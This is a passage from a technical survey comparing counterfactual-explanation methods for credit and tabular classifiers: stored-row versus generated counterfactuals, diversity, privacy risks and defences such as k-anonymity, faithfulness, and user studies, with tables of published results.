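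FACE loses more coverage because it requires a well-populated path to the stored row. On a dataset of credit card defaults, *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) reports that FACE found a counterfactual for 45% to 54% of inputs, depending on the classifier. DiCE, which computes new records, found one for at least 99%, but its counterfactuals were five to seven times as far from the inputs as FACE's and sometimes lay off the data manifold. Part of the difference in distance may come from the inputs for which FACE found no counterfactual, which were probably the remote ones.

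### Several answers from one table

An applicant who cannot follow one suggestion needs a different one, but the next-nearest row is often too similar to help. Suppose the bank's table contains four approved renters: (32, 11, 46, rent), (33, 11, 47, rent), (33, 12, 45, rent) and (25, 3, 90, rent). With NICE's distance and the ranges of the larger population (50 years of age, 40 years employed and 100 thousand of income), the first three are 0.545 to 0.58 from the applicant and the fourth is 0.645 away. A search for the three nearest rows therefore returns three people in their early thirties with 11 or 12 years of work and incomes of 45 to 47 thousand, and misses the only customer who got a loan through income alone. This is common because rows close to the same input tend to be close to each other.

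Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, made diversity part of the search. Their method, DiCE, optimises k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k together:

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

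The first two terms are the usual ones for the decision and the distance from the input x. The third rewards sets whose members are far apart. Each entry of the matrix K is 1 for two identical records and shrinks towards 0 as the distance between them grows. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − K₁₂², so it is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 if they are very different.

In the example, the first two renters are 0.03 apart, which gives a determinant of 1 − (1/1.03)² = 0.06. The first and the fourth are 0.78 apart, which gives 0.68. A method that picks pairs by this score would include the high earner.

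DiCE starts from random records and improves them by gradient descent for up to 5,000 steps. Gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of changed features, because that number only takes whole values, so DiCE reduces it afterwards. Users can set a range for each feature or exclude it from the search.

The objective contains no term for plausibility. The records (24, 14, 30, rent) and (24, 2, 90, rent) are both valid, and their determinant of 0.72 is slightly better than that of the two real customers, but the first record describes someone who started work at ten. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that changing features independently can produce advice such as getting a higher degree while becoming younger, and they propose filtering the results with causal rules.

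*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* also found, in a test on 140 datasets, that more diverse counterfactuals could be less plausible. Its method, DANCE, combines the determinant with a penalty for breaking learned relationships between columns. DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues, run three times per input, gave significantly more diverse counterfactuals than DANCE. But Wachter and colleagues' method ranked at the high end for diversity and the low end for plausibility. DANCE optimises the same plausibility score used in the test, which favours DANCE but does not explain why the other method's diverse counterfactuals fitted the data so badly.

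Sparsity also limits diversity, because counterfactuals that change only one or two features cannot differ from each other as much. On the German credit data, *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports that the random-sampling version of DiCE left 88% of features unchanged and had a diversity score of 15%. The paper's own method, L2C, left 61% unchanged and scored 37%.

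The determinant can also be applied to real records. A bank could find the 50 nearest approved customers and choose the set of three with the highest determinant, so every counterfactual would still be a real customer. This works only if the table contains approved customers who qualified in different ways.

A generative model can keep drawing new candidates, but they may not be varied. If 2% of the approved customers like this applicant qualified through income alone, five draws from a perfect model would miss that route about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ = 0.90). Variety also depends on the search method. LAPACE provides several answers, one for each cluster in the desired class, while CRUDS gave nearly everyone the same record.

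### Sparse regions and small groups

People who differ from most others in the table have the fewest stored rows similar to their own. Suppose four of the bank's 2,000 approved customers live in housing provided by their employer. A refused applicant with such housing has only four possible counterfactuals that keep it, and all four may differ greatly from the applicant in age and income. If housing is allowed to change, the nearest approved customer is probably a renter, so the explanation includes moving house, which may have nothing to do with the decision.

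Past refusals can cause the same shortage. If the bank used to turn down most applicants from one neighbourhood, its table contains few approved customers from there, and a method that looks for similar approved customers has to use the records of people who live elsewhere as counterfactuals for new applicants from that neighbourhood.

Yuan and colleagues cite such biases as a reason to prefer synthetic counterfactuals, but a generative model trained on the same table learns from the same four examples. A VAE's decoder may never output such a rare category. A group of four in 2,000 may also lie entirely below a density threshold like PPCEF's, and then every acceptable counterfactual takes the applicant out of the group.

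A generative model could do better by applying what it has learned from other customers, for example how income rises with years of employment. Recombination does something similar when it copies a renter's income into the applicant's record. Both assume that the relationship also holds in the small group, and four records are too few to check this. The main benchmark results are averages over many inputs, so they cannot be used to tell which family works better for such applicants.

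### Explanations that disclose a real person

Giving people stored rows as explanations also discloses personal data. Someone can combine an explanation with public information to find out whose record it came from, which *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) named an explanation linkage attack.

*Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) gives the example of Lisa, a single 21-year-old woman in Brussels who earns $50,000 and whose credit application fails. The explanation says that she would have got the credit if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. The method took these values from the record of Fiona, the only 24-year-old woman from Antwerp in the data. If Lisa can identify Fiona from a public list, such as a voter register, she learns that Fiona earns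 $60,000. She also learns that Fiona is single, because the explanation would have mentioned relationship status if theirs differed. Anyone who knows their own data and how the method works can therefore reconstruct the whole row from a short explanation.

Age, sex and city are quasi-identifiers, details that do not name a person but may identify one when combined. Goethals cites an estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of people in the United States.

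Recombining methods disclose less, since most of the values they return are the applicant's own. But NICE can copy the entire neighbour, and Goethals points out that even a slightly altered row may let an attacker guess the private values with high confidence.

### The cost of k-anonymity

Goethals and colleagues propose making the quasi-identifiers less precise until they fit at least k people in the data, a standard known as k-anonymity. In the example, the algorithm merges Fiona's record with that of Gina, a 27-year-old woman in Antwerp who also got credit, and Lisa's explanation now gives an age range of 24 to 27. A third woman, Ingrid, also falls in this range, so the description fits three people.

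The blurred explanation may no longer be valid. If the classifier accepts someone with Fiona's other details at ages 24 and 25 but not at 26 or 27, only half of the people it describes would get credit. Goethals calls this share the explanation's pureness. The algorithm, CF-K, repeatedly widens the ranges to include a nearby record with the desired decision until the description fits k people, then adjusts the ranges to improve the result.

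Goethals tested it with k = 10 on six datasets, using whole rows from NICE to explain a random forest. The table compares it with a method that makes the entire dataset 10-anonymous before any explanations are generated. Information loss is the average share of a quasi-identifier's full range that the blurred value covers.

| Dataset | People with unique quasi-identifiers | Information loss, CF-K | Information loss, whole dataset | Pureness, CF-K | Pureness, whole dataset |
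|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 3.2% | 0.6% | 16.0% | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| CMC (contraception) | 4.4% | 3.8% | 7.1% | 93.2% | 69.2% |
| German credit | 83.7% | 21.4% | 59.6% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Heart disease | 4.6% | 2.8% | 53.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital costs | 6.3% | 3.4% | 26.0% | 91.4% | 63.8% |
| Informs (income) | 76.2% | 10.0% | 36.3% | 85.3% | 72.4% |

Blurring only the explanations loses much less detail than blurring all the data, because most stored rows never appear in an explanation. The loss is still considerable where nearly everyone is unique, as in the German credit data. In five of the six datasets, it was also larger for the minority group, whose members share their public details with fewer people. On the German credit data, the blurred records were closer to real ones than the records NICE assembled with its plausibility reward (a distance of 1.22 against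 2.48 to the nearest real record), though any near-copy of a real record scores well on this measure.

The protection is limited because, if all k people earn the same, an attacker learns the income without knowing which of them the record belongs to. In Goethals's example, Fiona and Ingrid are both single and each earn $60,000, so two of the three possible women match the disclosed details. An attacker may also combine several explanations or use background knowledge.

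*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* reports that validity fell sharply when sets of counterfactuals were made 2-anonymous, and that many attacks that test whether a profile matches fewer than k people still succeeded against DiCE. Goethals's pureness figures show a smaller loss, probably because CF-K checks the classifier's decision while it blurs values, whereas this test anonymised finished sets.

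### Protecting the person who asks

*Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) aims to protect the applicant by letting them obtain the nearest approved record without revealing their own features to the institution that stores the data. *What If, But Privately* (2025) continues this work. Hiding Lisa's details from the bank would not stop her from learning Fiona's, so a bank that returns real rows might need both private retrieval and blurring of stored records.

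### Whether generated counterfactuals are safer

A generated record normally doesn't describe a real person, so showing it avoids the most direct form of disclosure. It can still reveal who was in the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's record was used for training. That fact is itself sensitive if, for instance, everyone in the table has the same disease.

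Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, tested how well an attacker could distinguish people in the training data from an equal number who were not in it, using only a collection of counterfactuals and a small sample from the same population. They combined six attacks that other researchers had designed for synthetic data. Most of these attacks check whether the released records are more concentrated around a person than the population sample is, a sign that the generator has memorised that person.

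The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Stored rows (DiCE-KDTree) | NICE | DiCE, gradient search | Wachter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 0.624 | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.694 |
| HELOC | 0.534 | 0.515 | 0.491 | 0.495 |
| Adult (census) | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
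| ACS income | 0.510 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.513 |

Babaei and colleagues conclude that on HELOC and Compas, methods based on real records are more vulnerable to the attack, and that on the two income datasets the attack does little better than guessing. Their results fit this conclusion on HELOC and on the income datasets, where the attack was close to guessing against every method. On Compas, however, it worked best against the method of Wachter and colleagues, which copies no records.

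The Compas scores may reflect the design of the test more than the methods being tested. The researchers removed any non-member whose record also occurred in the training data. Compas is a small dataset with only eight features, so many people share a record, and this step leaves mostly people with unusual records among the non-members. An attack could then score well by recognising common profiles, without detecting any leak.

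The averages also understate the risk to the most exposed people. Most training records never appear as a counterfactual, so a method that returns real rows reveals little about a randomly chosen member, but it exposes in full the records it does return. A measure that reflects more of this risk is the share of members the attack identifies when it may wrongly flag only 1% of non-members. On HELOC, that share was 4.7% from stored rows and 0.9% from the counterfactuals of either computing method. On the census data, it was 3.1% from stored rows and about 1% from the computing methods.

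The difference is clearest in exact matches with training records. The two methods that compute new values almost never produced one. NICE's counterfactuals almost never matched a training record on HELOC, which has 23 features, but matched three on average on Compas. When a table has few columns, recombining values can easily reproduce a real person's record.

None of the four methods searches a VAE or another trained generative model, so the experiment does not measure how much such models leak. Some leakage seems likely, because the attacks were effective enough against synthetic data to become standard tests, and large networks can memorise small datasets. A search for the most plausible record might then return a near copy of a real one. Goethals makes the same point about methods that aim for the data manifold.

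The classifier can also leak information about its training records, whatever the source of the counterfactual. Classifiers often treat their training records differently from new ones, so an older attack, which Babaei and colleagues used for comparison, measures how far a person's record lies from its counterfactual. This attack needs access to the system and was usually weaker, but it scored 0.652 against DiCE's gradient search on Compas, compared with 0.602 for the combined attack.

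Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee. It adds calibrated noise so that including or excluding any one person can change the probability of each output only slightly. Developers can train a generative model this way, as the team behind the release of Israel's birth registry did. A method that returns stored rows unchanged cannot offer a comparable guarantee, because removing Fiona from the data would make her record impossible to return. But the noise also obscures patterns that only a few records support, so a model trained with differential privacy would probably produce its least realistic counterfactuals for the four customers in employer housing.

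## Whether realism makes an explanation more faithful or more useful

The drawbacks of relying on stored records may be worth accepting if realistic counterfactuals represent the classifier more accurately or help people more than unrealistic ones do. Researchers have tested the first possibility on classifiers and the second in studies of people.

### Connection to correctly classified records

A classifier assigns a class to every possible record, even those unlike its training data, and some of those decisions are accidents of training. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, give two examples from equally accurate classifiers. A random forest had a small pocket of one class inside the region of another, and a support vector classifier made a questionable decision about a distant corner that contained no data. A counterfactual in such an area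 is valid, but no known case supports it. Laugel and colleagues argue that a physician would find such an explanation useless, if not dangerous.

They call a counterfactual e justified if a continuous path links it to a training record a that the classifier correctly places in the same class, and the decision stays the same all along the path. Formally, there must be a continuous function h with

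$$h(0)=a,\qquad h(1)=e,\qquad f(h(t))=f(e)\ \text{ for all } t\in[0,1]$$

where f is the classifier. In practice, they look for a chain of sampled records, each within a small distance ε of the next and all with the same decision. FACE also uses paths, but its path runs from the applicant to the counterfactual and has to cross the decision boundary on the way.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a random forest that approves a small pocket of applicants, 24-year-olds who earn between 33 and 34 thousand, and refuses everyone around it. The record (24, 2, 33.5, rent) is then valid, close to the applicant and probably quite typical. But if the pocket contains no correctly approved customer, the counterfactual is unjustified, because every path from it to such a customer passes through refusals.

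Conversely, an impossible record can be justified, as the 24-year-old with 14 years of work is under the bank's original formula. On a straight line from (24, 14, 30, rent) to record A, the score rises steadily from 10 to 17.2, so the classifier approves every point. The same argument works for any linear classifier, and Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals. Their test therefore detects odd behaviour in the classifier rather than unrealistic records.

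To find out how common the problem is, they drew random records around each test input, up to the distance of the nearest correctly classified training record of another class, and checked which of the records that changed the decision were justified. For inputs where at least a quarter of the decision-changing records were unjustified, they also ran three explanation methods. HCLS searches for the record with the highest classifier confidence within a fixed distance, Growing Spheres for the closest counterfactual, and LORE for one that changes few features.

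| Dataset and classifier | Inputs with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Justified, HCLS | Justified, Growing Spheres | Justified, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

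The methods failed for up to 37% of the inputs selected for being risky. The worst results were on Iris, where the average share of unjustified records was close to zero, which means few inputs can have qualified for the test. On the housing and recidivism data, at least 84% of the counterfactuals were justified even in risky neighbourhoods.

Laugel and colleagues conclude that using training records "seems to remain necessary" until better methods exist. This supports native counterfactuals, since a correctly classified training row is justified by definition. It gives less support to recombination, because a hybrid of two real records can fall in a pocket like any other new record. The experiment did not test any method that returns or recombines rows, or any VAE search. Anyone with the training data could also run the chain test on generated candidates and discard the unjustified ones.

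### Survival when the classifier changes

If the bank retrains its classifier while an applicant is working towards a counterfactual, the new classifier may refuse them even if they reach it. Classifiers can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual people, which is called predictive multiplicity. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) tested whether counterfactuals in well-populated regions more often remain valid when the classifier changes.

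They used two credit datasets, GMSC and HELOC. Two of the three methods, Growing Spheres and an integer-programming method for linear classifiers, look for small changes. The third was their own VAE search, C-CHVAE. They generated counterfactuals for one classifier and counted how many also got the desired decision from other classifiers. Some of these classifiers were of the same type and had a similar error rate, and others were of a different type.

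The VAE's counterfactuals remained valid more often with almost every alternative classifier, except on HELOC, where they did slightly worse than the others when a linear model replaced a random forest. They also required larger changes, as in C-CHVAE's original tests. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that restricting the search to records that could occur can never reduce the change needed to reach the closest counterfactual. They also show that with a perfect generative model, this change would be less than twice as large as in an unrestricted search, but real encoders and decoders are imperfect and may require larger changes.

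One client in the GMSC data had three payments that were 30 to 59 days late and four that were more than 90 days late. The integer-programming method lowered the first number to two but raised the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to two, which makes little sense as advice for someone who wants credit. Growing Spheres produced a counterfactual with −0.13 real-estate loans, which is impossible. The VAE set all the late payments to zero and barely changed anything else. The resulting record resembles those of most correctly approved customers in the data, who pay on time, but this client would have to erase seven late payments to match it.

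The larger changes make the result harder to interpret. As with the second-classifier score, a counterfactual may survive because it lies further past the decision boundary, not because it is realistic. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not compare counterfactuals with the same classifier confidence, so density and distance past the boundary may both have contributed. They also did not test stored rows, although whole rows passed a second classifier most often in the NICE experiment.

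### Realism from a second model

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) raise the opposite concern to Laugel's team in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. If a classifier behaves strangely in some regions, an explanation that avoids those regions may give a false impression of it. They object that methods such as REVISE get their realism from a separate generative model, so the counterfactual may reflect what the VAE has learned about customers rather than anything the classifier has learned.

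A valid counterfactual changes the classifier's prediction as intended, but it may not faithfully show what the classifier has learned. In one example, three methods each altered an image of a nine until the classifier labelled it a seven with high confidence. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original nine, another looked like meaningless interference, and REVISE's looked much more like a seven. All three were valid, but looking only at REVISE's image would suggest that the classifier had learned sensibly what a seven looks like.

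They therefore define a counterfactual as faithful if it could have come from the distribution of records that the classifier itself associates with the desired class. To estimate this distribution, they use the classifier's raw output for the class, before its conversion into a probability. The negative of this output is the energy E, so records that the classifier strongly associates with the class have low energy. Starting from a random record, the following procedure moves step by step towards lower energy, with some noise:

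$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla_x E(x_j\mid y')+\epsilon_j r_j$$

Here y′ is the desired class, ε_j the step size and r_j random Gaussian noise. Many runs give a set S of sampled records, and the unfaithfulness of a counterfactual x′ is its average distance to them:

$$\mathrm{unfaith}(x')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

Their implausibility measure has the same form but uses real records of the desired class instead of S. It averages over many records, so a copied row gets no automatic advantage, and records near the middle of the class tend to get the best scores.

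Their own method, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the objective of Wachter and colleagues. One penalizes the counterfactual's energy, and the other penalizes records about which the classifier is uncertain. The second uses conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of reasonable classes and makes the set larger when the classifier is less sure. A variant, ECCCo+, searches in a space made from only the main directions of variation in the data.

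The table shows results for ordinary neural networks and for energy-based ones, which are also trained to model the records themselves. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Housing, ordinary: unfaithfulness | Housing, ordinary: implausibility | Housing, energy-based: unfaithfulness | Housing, energy-based: implausibility | GMSC, ordinary: unfaithfulness | GMSC, ordinary: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
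| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 3.84 | 2.13 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 3.79 | 1.81 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 | 4.09 | 0.63 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 | 4.10 | 0.95 |

With ordinary networks, REVISE produced by far the most plausible counterfactuals, but ECCCo's were more faithful. Altmeyer and colleagues think ECCCo's counterfactuals were implausible because they accurately reflected networks that had not learned what real records look like. With the energy-based networks, REVISE and ECCCo were about equally faithful, so realism and faithfulness need not conflict when the classifier models the data well.

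Comparing REVISE, which uses a VAE, with Wachter and colleagues' method, which uses no generative model, weakens the case against VAEs. REVISE was slightly more faithful on the housing data and practically equal on GMSC, so the VAE did not make explanations less faithful than a plain search would have. ECCCo was more faithful than both, but it minimises the same energy that guides the sampling used to compute the faithfulness score. Altmeyer and colleagues also found that ECCCo sometimes overshot on the energy term, which could explain some of the implausibility of its counterfactuals.

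A deeper problem is that the measure, which is meant to show how well an explanation reflects a classifier's behaviour, can give different scores to two ordinary classifiers that behave identically. Suppose the bank's network outputs one number for approval and one for refusal, and computes its probabilities from the difference. Adding 5 to both numbers for every applicant under 30 would change no decision and no probability. But it would lower the energy of young approved applicants, so the procedure would sample more of them and the faithfulness scores would change.

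### Stored rows and the same objection

Altmeyer and colleagues did not test whole-row methods, but they mention FACE alongside REVISE as relying on a separate model, because FACE uses a density estimate. A plain nearest-neighbour search has no second model, but its realism still comes from the table, and the classifier only determines which rows are eligible.

Suppose two classifiers make the same decision about every record in the bank's table, but only one would approve a 24-year-old with 24 years of work. A search that returns whole records from the table gives both classifiers identical explanations, so readers could not discover the difference. NICE might reveal it, because it runs the classifier on hybrid records that are not in the table.

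How much this matters depends on who wants the explanation. An auditor looking for faults would want to know that the classifier lacks the employment rule. A refused applicant can't become an impossible person, so they lose nothing useful if counterfactuals leave out such cases. Real rows can also reveal odd behaviour when it affects real people, as they did with the census network that treated small capital gains as a sign of low income.

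The two research teams would disagree about the pocket in the random forest in the same way. Laugel and colleagues would keep it out of explanations because no real case supports it. Altmeyer and colleagues would argue that it is part of what the classifier has learned, and that hiding it could make an unreliable classifier look trustworthy.

### Training the classifier to have realistic counterfactuals

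A bank can avoid this conflict by changing the classifier. *Counterfactual Training*, a later project that Altmeyer also worked on, generates counterfactuals while the classifier is still learning and pairs each one, x′, with a real record x⁺ of the desired class y′. It then adds this term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$E(x^+\mid y')-E(x'\mid y')$$

The term trains the classifier to associate the class more strongly with the real record than with the counterfactual, so the search should end closer to real records as training continues. The method also saves counterfactuals from early in each search, when they still differ little from the input, and trains the classifier not to change its decision about them.

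The team compared this with conventional training of the same kind of neural network. They produced the counterfactuals using ECCCo without its uncertainty penalty. The first score in the table is the average distance from the counterfactuals to real records of the desired class. The second compares the whole set of counterfactuals with a set of real records and is zero when the two distributions match.

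| Dataset | Fall in average distance | Fall in distribution score | Valid, conventional training | Valid, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 0.2% (not significant) | 34% | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | 11% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| GMSC | 11% | 25% | 100% | 94% |

The plausibility scores cover only valid counterfactuals. On the census and credit card data, more than a quarter of the searches failed after the new training. If those were the hard cases, leaving them out could explain part of the improvement. The housing result does not have this problem because every search succeeded with both kinds of training.

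The new training also made the classifiers much harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input, though it noticeably lowered ordinary accuracy on GMSC. When the team used REVISE to generate the counterfactuals during training, the gains were often smaller and plausibility was more likely to get worse. They had expected this because REVISE's counterfactuals depend heavily on the VAE, so they give the classifier less information about its mistakes.

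This approach doesn't need a stored table or a second model to make counterfactuals realistic. But it works only for someone who can retrain the classifier, and it doesn't explain decisions the old classifier has already made.

### How rarely researchers asked users

The tests so far measure properties of classifiers and records, not whether people find realistic counterfactuals more convincing or more useful. For years, few researchers checked this. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 100 methods and report that researchers had tested only 21% of them with users. Elsewhere they give the count as 25 papers. Only seven papers compared one method with another.

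Keane and colleagues found in their review that most claims about plausibility rested on intuition and on computed scores that built in the same assumptions. For instance, the designers of a generative method would call its counterfactuals plausible because they lay within the data distribution, without asking anyone whether they seemed plausible. Two of the reviewers, Keane and Smyth, had themselves argued, without testing it on users, that real experiences are inherently plausible.

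The review also describes early evidence from a series of experiments at the University of Ulm, in which people rated explanations with two or three changed features as much better than those with one. If that holds generally, people may not like the sparsest counterfactual best, and Keane and Smyth's proposed limit of one or two changes may be slightly too strict.

### Stored rows in a learning game

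Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, ran what they describe as the first user study of whether a plausibility constraint helps. They recruited 100 people online to play a game about feeding a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, the player chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank depending on the combination. After every second round, the game showed the player which choices would have led to better results.

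A decision tree controlled the pack's growth. Its training data followed a hidden rule: growth increased with the amount of plant 2, but only if the player also chose either one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. One group of players received the closest counterfactual to each choice, while the other received only native counterfactuals, taken from the tree's training data.

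Kuhl and colleagues expected the group with stored counterfactuals to learn more, because repeatedly seeing real examples might give people a better idea of the data. After excluding careless players and other unreliable data, they analysed data from 74 people, 40 with closest counterfactuals and 34 with stored ones. The group with the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds, although the difference over the whole game was not significant. The groups made their choices equally quickly and rated the explanations about equally helpful.

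A less prominent result slightly favours the stored-row group instead. When asked afterwards which plants mattered, its players gave 3.2 correct answers out of five on average, compared with 2.9 in the other group. Only the stored-row group did significantly better than guessing, but the difference between the groups was not significant. The closest counterfactuals may have helped players improve their next choice without helping them work out the rule.

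The way the researchers built the data limits what the game can show about realism. They generated every combination of plants equally often, then kept a random sample of 10,922 records from nearly 3.3 million so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. A combination missing from the sample was therefore just as possible as one that remained, and just as common in the full data. The stored counterfactuals were realistic only in the sense that they were records in the sample. Players who were shown them got feedback that was further from their own choices but no more typical or possible.

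The players also had no background knowledge of alien diets, so nothing in the game could look wrong to them in the way that starting work at age ten would look wrong to a loan applicant. Kuhl and colleagues chose an abstract setting so that differences in prior knowledge would not affect the results, and they caution against applying the findings beyond novices exploring an unfamiliar system. The experiment is good evidence that more distant counterfactuals help learners less, but it can't show whether people with relevant knowledge would learn more from (34, 12, 48, rent) than from an impossible record closer to their own.

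### What people value in an explanation

People who rate familiar situations can again draw on background knowledge. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of 30 scenarios by 196 people, after excluding 10 of the original 206. Most scenarios came from methods run on tables such as the census data, but the researchers altered some to make them clearer or to cover a wider range of quality. Each person rated their overall satisfaction and seven other qualities.

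The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether someone could make the suggested changes) and trust (the belief that the changes would produce the desired outcome). These are closer to actionability and validity than to plausibility. A real record can still seem unfeasible to match, as the record of the 25-year-old renter earning 90 thousand would to the original applicant.

When Domnich and colleagues left out feasibility and trust, the other five qualities still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction, partly because the ratings tended to rise and fall together. Someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything, so a strong correlation between feasibility and satisfaction does not prove that making an explanation more feasible would make people more satisfied.

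An explanation can also satisfy people without helping them understand the system. Domnich and colleagues cite one experiment in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions of a system's behaviour. In another, counterfactuals improved predictions without reliably increasing trust. Participants in Domnich and colleagues' own study only gave ratings, so it cannot show whether the explanations they preferred would have led to better decisions.

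### Human ratings and computed scores

If computed scores matched human judgement, researchers could use them in place of user studies. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, with 167 people and 85 counterfactuals from three tabular datasets on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each person saw 12 explanations as tables with the changed features highlighted. They rated whether each explanation was plausible, understandable, sufficiently detailed and satisfying, and whether the predicted class seemed accurate.

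The researchers compared the ratings with seven computed scores. Three relate to realism: the average distance to the five nearest training records, the agreement of a second classifier, and a score comparing distance to the predicted class with distance to other classes. The correlations between scores and ratings were generally weak and varied considerably between datasets. Adding more scores to a model that predicted the ratings did not reliably improve its predictions and often made them worse.

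With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a score with a much weaker correlation would be a poor substitute for human judgement anyway. The counterfactuals also received similar average ratings, which left little variation for any score to predict, and participants often disagreed with each other.

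The participants may not have judged realism separately. The study asked whether "the provided explanation" was plausible, which someone could take to mean that the classifier's reasoning made sense, not that the altered record could describe a real mushroom or patient. A single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the five ratings, so the researchers merged them into one quality score for the rest of the analysis. People's ideas of what is realistic may also differ from what is in the data, as when a participant in an earlier study objected to one of FACE's counterfactuals.

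The results give reason to doubt that a better plausibility score means a better explanation for users. They include no direct comparison between stored rows and VAE output, because all 85 counterfactuals came from the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise.
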